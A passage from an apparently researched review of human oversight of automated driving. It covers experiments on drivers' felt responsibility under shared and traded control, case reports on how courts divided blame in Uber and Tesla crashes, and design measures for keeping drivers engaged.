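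Drivers responded much sooner to the failure under shared control than under traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also had more time to spare before a collision, by 0.35 standard deviations, and their peak steering force was lower. This fits the idea that shared control keeps drivers engaged. The reaction times are not perfectly comparable, though, because the researchers timed the response from the first conflict between the two forces under shared control, and from the switch of authority under traded control. Their version of traded control was also deliberately simple and gave no takeover requests, so a better design might improve the results.

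After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt for the driving task. The ratings were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly between them. Felt responsibility apparently depended little on how much a driver did. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, ratings did not rise when drivers took over more often or moved the car further from the automation's path.

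George and colleagues attribute the high ratings to the instruction to step in when the automation behaved unsafely. That is plausible, but the study could not test it because every participant received the instruction. The frequent failures also gave participants reason to feel needed. They had to save a motorcyclist every two minutes, whereas the driver at the roadworks had gone an hour without correcting anything. Participants drove for only about 14 minutes in total, too short a time to show whether the feeling of responsibility wears off.

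Their written comments describe what weakened it:

- One participant felt less responsible under traded control when physically disengaged from the wheel.
- Another felt less responsible under shared control when the wheel forced them into certain moves, and also when the car could evidently have finished the manoeuvre without them.
- Others mentioned a monotonous straight road and light traffic.

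Overtaking and distrust of an unfamiliar system had the opposite effect. These are mostly remarks by single participants, so they suggest causes without showing how common they are. Being passive and being overpowered are different problems, so making the wheel push harder might help a driver whose attention has drifted but make another feel that the decision is no longer theirs.

Drivers' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. Participants reported more control in trials where they had reacted later to the failure, the reverse of what the researchers expected. George and colleagues suggest that a late correction has to be larger, and a large correction feels more like being in control. If so, a driver who barely avoided a crash could feel more capable afterward than one who dealt with the problem early. Complacency among confident drivers doesn't fit the results, because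 shared control produced both a stronger sense of control and faster reactions.

The study confirmed only one of fifteen predicted links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings: drivers who fought the wheel more felt less understood by the car. The reversed result for control was also statistically significant, but it needs repeating because the study ran so many tests on so few people. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a real difference in felt responsibility between the modes. And a single question can't show whether participants meant that they had a duty to drive safely, had caused what happened or would deserve blame for a collision. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

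### How well people judge their own contribution

In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer compared how much people felt they contributed with how much they did contribute. They calculated the actual contribution with their entropy formula, which assigns a person a smaller share the more closely their choices follow the machine's output.

Participants played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw rectangles of different heights, decided whether each was a good or defective item, and gained or lost points. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. The researchers controlled each participant's ability by changing how much the heights overlapped, and the system's ability by changing how often the light was right. The weaker system classified 69% of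 items correctly and the stronger one 87%.

The first experiment had 60 students. The second had 30, all with weak ability, and compared the stronger system with an overcautious version, which caught nearly every defect but gave so many false alarms that only about half of the items it marked red were defective. The predicted share in the table is for a perfectly rational user, and the actual share comes from participants' choices. The researchers measured felt contribution by asking participants how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it.

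| Experiment | Participant's ability | System | Predicted share | Actual share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

People judged their contribution fairly well. The averages for felt contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual shares, although a correlation between six averages is weak evidence of how well any one person judged.

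The main exception to the predictions was among weak performers with a strong system. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light, as a rational user would have done nearly always. Instead they kept overruling it, and their actual share was more than three times what it should have been. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. Taking on more of a task is therefore not always the responsible thing to do. A driver who overrides a car that is steering correctly contributes more than one who doesn't intervene, but may cause a crash.

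How much people felt they contributed depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had done. This is worrying for drivers, since an advertisement can change their opinion of a system without changing what they need to do. The evidence that people's opinion of the system affected how much they felt they contributed is weaker than the evidence for the averages, because participants rated both in the same questionnaire and each answer could have influenced the other.

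These questions are about contribution, and a person can feel that they contributed little and still feel answerable. Participants also rated a statement that a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In all six conditions, they rated it higher than their own contribution. In the first experiment, for example, weak performers with the strong system gave their contribution an average of 2.5 and the statement 4.3. Douer and Meyer use the statement to compare judgments of oneself and of others, and they find little difference after rescaling the answers, but the questions also differ in wording. A simpler reading is that participants thought a user's responsibility shrinks more slowly than their contribution, which is how manuals and terms of use treat drivers.

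### The person acting and the person watching

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) repeated the task with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, classified the items, all with weak ability. The other sat behind and watched. Both saw the rectangles, the light, the decisions and the points, and separately filled in the same questionnaire.

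With the weak system, actors rated their contribution at 4.5 and observers rated it at 4.2. With the strong system, the actors' rating fell to 2.5, but the observers' rating fell only to 3.1. At the end, the researchers asked which system the actor had relied on more. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers meant more reliance on the strong system, actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0. Observers knew the strong system was better, but took less account of this than actors did when they rated the actor's contribution.

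The weak system and the actors were equally accurate, yet actors rated the system's ability below their own, while observers who saw the weak system first rated the two about the same. Douer and Meyer suspect the cause is the attribution error from social psychology, in which people explain others' behaviour by their character or skill and pay too little attention to their circumstances. They mention a similar pattern from their earlier work in a factory control room, where managers considered operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

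The experiment supports only a limited version of this idea. Averaged over both systems, observers did not rate the actors' contribution significantly higher than the actors did, and nobody asked the observers about blame. But the observers had watched every decision as it happened, so missing information can't easily explain why they distinguished less between the two systems than the actors did. People who only read about a crash, like the participants in the blame experiments, know far less about what the operator was working with.

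### Options that could not prevent the crash

A supervisor might feel less responsible if the system restricts what they can do. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short videos of flights. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that control was passing to the participant. Ten seconds later, six actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

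In the first nine flights, the AI never removed the correct action. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, although some looked sensible. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

Participants with a single option felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Having two options rather than six made no significant difference, so a second option seems to have been enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. The earlier experiment on agency, by contrast, had found a gradual decline as options disappeared.

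The participants in those larger groups could not have saved the drone either, because it would have crashed whichever button they picked. They presumably didn't know this and may have thought another button would have worked. Faas and colleagues write that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but on the final flight the choice only looked meaningful. The researchers do warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which keep an overseer feeling responsible without giving them any real influence. A steering wheel can also keep a driver feeling responsible when they have only half a second left to use it.

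Restricting the options made supervision safer only when it left a single option. Participants with one option chose correctly more often than the others on the first nine flights, while those with two or four did no better than those with six. With one option, the human was mostly confirming the AI's decision, and Faas and colleagues ask whether such oversight is worth requiring at all. Participants could still reject that option, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions. The study's participants were online volunteers with presumably little drone experience, and nobody could get hurt, so professionals may feel differently about a real crash.

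Participants also rated how responsible the AI and its developer were. Ratings of the developer did not change with the number of options. If a system takes away an operator's choices and so makes the operator feel less responsible, people do not necessarily consider its developer more responsible.

### What drivers think the car is doing

Outside the laboratory, drivers often don't know what their role is. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 people about what happens when a driver intervenes in partial or conditional automation. Most understood that braking makes them responsible for speed and distance, and that turning the wheel makes them responsible for steering. But they disagreed about whether the car still controls its speed after the driver turns the wheel, and whether it still steers after the driver presses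 the accelerator. Their expectations did not always match how partly automated cars on the market work.

In some of the crashes in the American investigation of Autopilot, the driver had accidentally overridden the system. Most people in the survey would have known that the driver was then responsible for steering. But knowing this helps only drivers who notice that they have intervened, and many of those who crashed probably had not.

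Drivers can confuse levels of automation even after a good briefing. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, took 16 drivers onto a public road near Gothenburg in a Volvo that offered both Level 2 and an apparent Level 3, in which a hidden person drove. The researchers explained each system beforehand, but eight drivers still confused the two, 25 times in all. Some let go of the wheel at Level 2, when they were supposed to be supervising, and others kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road at Level 3, when they didn't need to.

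Confusion that looks harmless can become dangerous. Two drivers failed to take over when the Level 3 system prompted them to, because they thought the alert was only about where their hands were. They moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons. They were willing to comply but had misunderstood the request. The researchers also tested a display redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer, but drivers confused the modes at least as often with it as with the older one. The researchers attribute most of the confusion to drivers not understanding what each system was for, and other errors to expectations from the media or drivers' own cars.

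Several drivers felt responsible for more than they had been told they were. One said that even with Level 3 on, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time". This driver argued that the person who switches a system on is responsible for that choice. Two others thought the law would hold them responsible.

Erhardsson and Lidander (2020), in *Who's in Charge?*, found the same tendency when they reanalysed interviews from a Volvo study in California. Participants had driven with a Level 2 system and with a simulated Level 4 system, which drove by itself in traffic jams and left them free to do other things. Of the 17 who commented on Level 2, 13 felt responsible for the driving, as they should have. But so did 10 of the 18 who commented on Level 4, where the car was responsible according to the manufacturer's instructions. Only two participants were right about both systems. People who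 felt responsible at Level 4 often explained that they had turned the system on and could turn it off. Feeling responsible may make them safer drivers, but it may also lead them to accept blame for failures that are the manufacturer's responsibility.

Long experience doesn't necessarily correct such beliefs. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name. They looked for passages in which drivers discussed safety or trust, and checked whether the car had done what the driver wanted. Drivers felt safe about the car's braking in 26 passages, but in seven of these it had braked in a way they did not want. Two drivers said they felt safe because they could quickly take over.

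One driver almost always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override the car if it braked suddenly. That is sensible, since a driver feels unwanted braking at once. The other described braking manually when the car was not slowing soon enough for a stop sign. This requires the driver to notice that the car is not responding, and on the Chalmers test track more than a quarter of the supervising drivers failed to do this or did it too late. The driver may well have succeeded every time so far, which would explain the driver's confidence but doesn't make the next failure easier to catch. The interviews concerned safety and trust and did not measure felt responsibility, and recruitment through social media probably attracted enthusiasts.

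### Asking people before and after they act

Surveys reach many more people than road tests, but people don't always do what they say. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, more than 99% of respondents said that drivers would keep their hands on the wheel after intervening in a partly automated car. On the road in Gothenburg, drivers who had just heard the rules still let go of the wheel at Level 2. The questions were not identical and the road group was very small, but a correct answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence that someone will act on it while driving.

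Imagined situations can also exaggerate how much automation reduces responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read about a legal decision made with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7 as the AI did more. But the scenarios described how much authority the human had, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had read. The Californian drivers, by contrast, had sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, and more than half still felt responsible.

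Answers given right after acting are better evidence of how operators feel, because people can draw on what just happened, but these answers have their own bias. George and colleagues collected every rating for automated driving just after the car had headed for a motorcyclist, when the driver had been reminded of the danger and had usually had to respond to it. Faas and colleagues asked about responsibility just after a crash. Neither experiment recorded how responsible people felt during a long, quiet period of supervision, when the feeling is most likely to fade and a reminder might still help.

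An investigator who interviews a driver after a crash has the same difficulty, because the driver may not have felt responsible again until the impact.

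## Case reports: how investigators, prosecutors and juries divided the blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had recorded both what its software detected and where its operator was looking, so investigators did not have to rely on the operator's memory. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds in tenths of a second.

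### The Uber test car in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental software, which did all the driving on a mapped route. Rafaela Vasquez, a paid operator, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her duties resembled those of a Level 2 driver, but she had three weeks' training and an employer who could check on her.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 107 metres away and travelling at about 71 km/h. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

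Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers expected false alarms, so they made the software wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, to give the operator time to take over if the danger was real. They also did not let it brake at full force when that would only soften a crash, not prevent it. Based on the speeds in the log, stopping in time would have taken roughly 0.85 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. That was more than the 0.71 g Uber allowed the software but less than the 0.92 g the car could manage on that road. The system did not warn Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before impact.

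The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car's standard braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Before setting off, Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, on which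 operators logged unusual events, but its records showed no such activity.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The road curved until 3.9 seconds before impact, and drivers in a curve rarely look beyond their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even a careful operator might not have noticed Herzberg as early as the radar detected her. After the curve, she was in clear view 74 metres ahead. The car was travelling at 20 metres a second and needed about 22 metres to stop, so the operator had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. The NTSB gives 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the time a full stop takes from the time left at constant speed. That method would understate the time available, because a car that is braking takes longer to arrive.

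An attentive operator who responded in 2.14 seconds, the Level 2 average that Zhang and colleagues found, would have stopped just in time. A slower one might have hit Herzberg at a lower speed, or missed her because she had time to walk clear. Vasquez could do almost nothing in the one second she had left, but she had so little time because she had looked away.

Uber's managers had made this kind of lapse more likely and harder to catch. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings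 before the crash. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on these drives, though the software was not designed to account for them.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added that Uber's managers had also become complacent, removing the second person because testing was going so well.

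Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB recognises the loss of vigilance as inevitable after 72 routine trips on the same route, yet still names the operator as the cause and everyone else only as contributors. The objection would be stronger if Vasquez's mind had simply wandered, but she set up a phone before the car left the garage. Even so, dozens of uneventful trips may have taught her that watching it was safe. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil damages suits. But readers who see one person named as the cause and a company listed below her will probably take that as a finding of fault.

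### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The criminal case took more than five years. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She recommended that police investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB published its findings about Uber's management eight months later.

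In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers argued that the grand jury had not heard information critical to the case (Phoenix New Times, *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). If she completes the probation, a court can reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article).

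The plea was arguably fairer than the original charge. Endangerment concerns the risk a person creates, and Vasquez created one by looking at her phone while responsible for an experimental car. A homicide conviction would have held her responsible for the death itself, to which several decisions at Uber also contributed. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. It isn't, but Vasquez would not have needed to if she had been watching.

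### Gardena and the BlueCruise charge

Unlike Vasquez, who was paid to supervise, the driver in Gardena, near Los Angeles, owned an ordinary Tesla. On 29 December 2019 his Model S left a freeway with Autopilot on, ran a red light at about 119 km/h and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at that time, so stopping was the driver's job. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had registered a hand on the wheel. The data also showed that nobody had touched the brake in the six minutes before the crash.

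Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. A driver who was looking ahead should have had ample time to brake for the end of a freeway and a red light. But a hand on the wheel doesn't show where someone is looking, and the Gardena driver may have watched the road and expected the car to stop, as some drivers on the Chalmers test track did. In that case he misunderstood the system rather than simply ignoring the road. That might reduce his blame but would hardly remove it, because stopping at a red light is among the first things a driver learns.

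In March 2024, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, killed two people on a motorway in Philadelphia. The collision was one of two in the NTSB's 2026 report on the system. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence. Drunk-driving cases are familiar to prosecutors, and this one would look much the same if the car had no automation. We can therefore learn little from the charge about how criminal courts would treat a sober driver who supervised the system badly.

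### Benavides v. Tesla

In the best-known civil case, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 100 km/h while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

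McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. He could have prevented the crash by leaving the phone on the floor or by stopping to pick it up. He had control, knowledge and opportunity, so he was not a moral crumple zone. The plaintiffs' case did not depend on his being one, because they argued that Tesla shared the fault for building and selling a system that made such inattention more likely.

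U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a geographic limit that would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera that checked whether he was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla had blamed the driver in earlier cases, sometimes successfully. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. In *Benavides*, the people harmed were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. The jury could therefore assign McGee much of the blame and still require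 Tesla to pay damages.

In August 2025 it did so, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes. Jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, gives the full compensation as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's part was

*0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) ≈ $42.6 million*

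and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. This made a total of about $243 million. McGee's 67% would come to about $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla reportedly turned down a chance to settle for $60 million before the trial.

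The Chamber mainly objects that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness, and that ordinary buyers did not expect the three missing features. It also argues that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The objection is reasonable for the third feature, especially since McGee had his foot on the accelerator. It is weaker against the first two, which would have acted before the emergency by making Autopilot unavailable or prompting McGee to look up.

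Much then depends on whether McGee would have looked for the phone if he had been steering the car himself. Nobody can be certain, because drivers of ordinary cars also reach for dropped phones. The jury had to estimate how much Autopilot contributed to his decision. There is no formula for this, but a third is a defensible estimate.

Some of the evidence almost didn't reach the jury. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), a highly critical commentary based on Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts, says the car uploaded its crash data to Tesla within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. A Tesla lawyer told a police investigator what to put in a written request, and the company then sent call logs and an owner's manual but no crash data. It later told the plaintiffs that the data did not exist. Tesla admitted having the data only after forensic experts found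 traces of the upload in the car's computer.

Even with the data, the two sides described McGee's conduct differently. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the record showed that his hands were off the wheel, while the Chamber's brief described him as steering with one hand. Both accounts come from advocates, and they imply different failures. If the car was steering, McGee's failure was partly one of supervision, but if he was steering, he was driving without looking.

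### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had argued, among other things, that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Electrek (2026) reports that the company also cited a pre-trial agreement that it said would cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Applied to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the cap would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

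Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or at least to apply the threefold limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, with its latest update in July.

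Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. That may be right, but it depends on what Tesla's managers knew and did, not on the percentage of fault assigned to McGee. A bar that knowingly serves a drunk customer who then drives into someone may deserve punishment even if the customer was mostly at fault.

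### Two settlements in 2026

Two other cases, in which the driver's fault was less obvious than McGee's, never reached a jury. In the first, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit Johna Story, 71, at high speed and killed her on an Arizona highway in 2023. She had got out of her car to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported in July that the case had settled on undisclosed terms.

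Story's death led NHTSA to investigate how the system copes with poor visibility. In crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect that glare or similar conditions were impairing its cameras until immediately before the collision. In some others, it did not alert the driver in time to react. These findings cover a group of crashes and do not establish what happened in this one. But sun that blinds a camera can also blind the driver, who may then be least able to supervise the system when it most needs supervision. This does not excuse a driver who speeds on without being able to see, but it makes it harder to treat the driver as a safeguard independent of the cameras.

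The other settlement concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a Californian motorway at about 4 a.m. in February 2023. The truck was parked diagonally across the lanes with its emergency lights on, protecting the scene of an earlier crash. Mendoza Martinez died and his brother was seriously injured. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and that the driver had generally kept contact with the wheel.

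An attentive driver should normally see a lit fire truck in time to brake, but nobody knows where Mendoza Martinez was looking or what he expected the car to do. His family argued that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do. Judge Vince Chhabria found the name "plausibly misleading" and let that claim continue, but he did not decide whether it was true. Tesla settled less than two months before the trial was due to begin on 26 October 2026. The trial would have dealt with a real case that closely resembled the missed interventions in Awad's experiments.

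### A driver who blamed Autopilot in Katy, Texas

Automation can also give operators an undeserved excuse. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76, and injuring her son-in-law. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Officers found no evidence of a mechanical fault, and the driver was sober and cooperated. Within a week, the family sued both Tesla and the driver and repeated the driver's claim in their lawsuit.

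The NTSB then found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without the record of the accelerator, investigators would have had a cooperative driver, a car with a controversial system and no obvious other explanation, and some would probably have suspected the software.

The driver may not have been lying. Autopilot may well have been on when he pressed the pedal, and someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can sincerely believe that the car sped up by itself. The data show that he pressed the accelerator, but not why. Pressing it by mistake deserves less blame than doing so deliberately, but in either case the driver, not the software, made the car speed up.

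The finding weakens the lawsuit against Tesla but may not end it. In the Key Largo crash, McGee also overrode Autopilot with the accelerator, and a jury still assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla. But the plaintiffs in that case could argue that Autopilot had encouraged McGee to look away. It is harder to argue that Autopilot encouraged the driver in Katy to push the accelerator to the floor.

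### Criminal and civil outcomes

Criminal punishment fell on individual operators, while the only large award made public was against a company, Tesla, which is appealing.

| Crash | Outcome for the operator | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' probation | No criminal charge; settled with the family |
| Gardena, 2019 | No contest to vehicular manslaughter, two years' probation | No criminal charge |
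| Key Largo, 2019 | Settled; 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault; about $243 million, under appeal |
| Arizona, 2023 | Sued together with Tesla | Settled, terms undisclosed |
| California, 2023 | Died in the crash | Settled, terms undisclosed |
| Katy, 2026 | Sued together with Tesla | Sued |

Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs have to prove different things, which explains some of this. A prosecutor must show beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant was criminally at fault, and the cabin video and phone records were strong evidence of that against Vasquez. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to find a crime in decisions about staffing, radar and braking that different people had made over many months, and each of them could blame someone else. A civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a civil jury can divide the fault.

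Civil lawyers also have a financial reason to pursue companies, since few drivers could pay more than a small part of what the Florida jury awarded. The size of the damages against Tesla is therefore poor evidence that people blame makers more. The same jurors judged McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, and most of what Tesla owed was punishment for its own conduct. Plaintiffs also sued the drivers in the Arizona and Katy cases.

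Vasquez could have prevented her crash by watching the road, and the driver in Gardena could almost certainly have done the same, so the two convictions do not show courts punishing people for unavoidable crashes. Vasquez has a stronger complaint that others escaped punishment. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) notes that headlines first focused on Uber and shifted to the distracted driver within days, which fits Elish's pattern. Managers at Uber could have reviewed the videos or kept a second person in the car, and they had more time to think than Vasquez had on the road. She was still at fault, but their failures make it hard to defend a result in which only she has a criminal record.

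### Cases that stay out of sight

Half a dozen well-known cases cannot show how often operators take unfair blame. Prosecutors tend to choose cases they can win, and evidence of phone use or a high blood alcohol reading helps them win. A sober driver who was watching the road and reacted half a second too late is much harder to convict. Prosecutors may leave such drivers alone, in which case the criminal courts treat them fairly. Or many of these drivers may accept a fine for careless driving because they assume the crash was their fault. The well-known cases would miss both outcomes, since neither would make the national news.

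Settlements remove another group of cases. Companies have most reason to settle when they fear what a jury might do, so verdicts don't reliably show how jurors would divide the blame across all crashes. The bias could go either way. If Tesla settles its weakest cases, drivers will seem more culpable in the cases that reach a jury than they would across all crashes. But *Benavides* reached a jury partly because Tesla rejected a settlement much smaller than the verdict, and a single huge verdict can make juries seem more hostile to carmakers than they are.

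A better test would start from all serious crashes with the automation on and record which drivers prosecutors charged. Researchers could start with NHTSA's estimates of how long hazards were visible before Autopilot crashes, but they would also need the charging decisions and a reliable account of what the car was doing in each crash. If drivers who had less than two seconds to see the hazard faced charges as often as those who had ten, that would be strong evidence of unfair blame.

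A police report may not mention automation. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an SUV head-on, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and press reports did not mention automation. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, later matched the crash to a partly redacted report in which Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged".

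That entry does not show that the software steered the car off the road. The federal rule covers any crash in which the system was on within 30 seconds of impact, so the driver might have taken over first. The Katy case shows that knowing only that automation was involved can be misleading. But investigators who don't know that the system was on have no reason to ask what it did. If the software did cause the crash, the New Jersey driver's best defence may be data that Tesla holds.

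## Design measures and the evidence for them

The data Tesla holds might clear the New Jersey driver of blame. Better records make blame more accurate, but they don't help anyone avoid a collision. Other measures try to make drivers more able to step in, or to make them feel more responsible for doing so. Of these two effects, only greater ability makes blame fairer, so reminders and training courses should be judged by whether drivers respond better after them.

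### Keeping the driver steering

One way to keep supervisors attentive is to have them steer alongside the automation (haptic shared control) instead of taking over only when needed (traded control). *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate its three authors had held in their lectures for ten years. It starts from six problems with automation: people lose track of the situation or the active mode, lose skill, have too much or too little to do, change their behaviour, misuse the system or refuse to use it. One author thinks shared control may remedy these problems, while another replies that traded control is the more promising way to make roads safer. They finally agree that shared control does better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones.

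Shared control is a plausible compromise. On an empty motorway, the automation may steer well for hours, and a driver's constant corrections add little. In busier traffic, a driver who is already holding the wheel can feel a wrong turn begin and resist it immediately. But shared control takes effort that many buyers wanted to avoid, and a driver who relies on the guidance may steer badly if it suddenly stops or pulls the wrong way.

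The results of the Delft simulator experiment support shared control, but George and colleagues made the car fail in every automated trial, so drivers had good reason to stay alert. If a car fails only once a year, its driver may learn to rest their hands on the wheel and follow its movements.

Some cars on sale already allow a mild form of sharing: the driver can adjust the steering without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to such systems are more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. The finding comes from a survey of 1,260 owners, in which these drivers were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Surveys are a weak guide to what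 people do on the road, and the makes differ in other ways, such as whether they permit hands-free driving. The design also keeps the automatic steering on after a small correction, so the driver can't switch it off by accident. Such accidental switch-offs happened in 111 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

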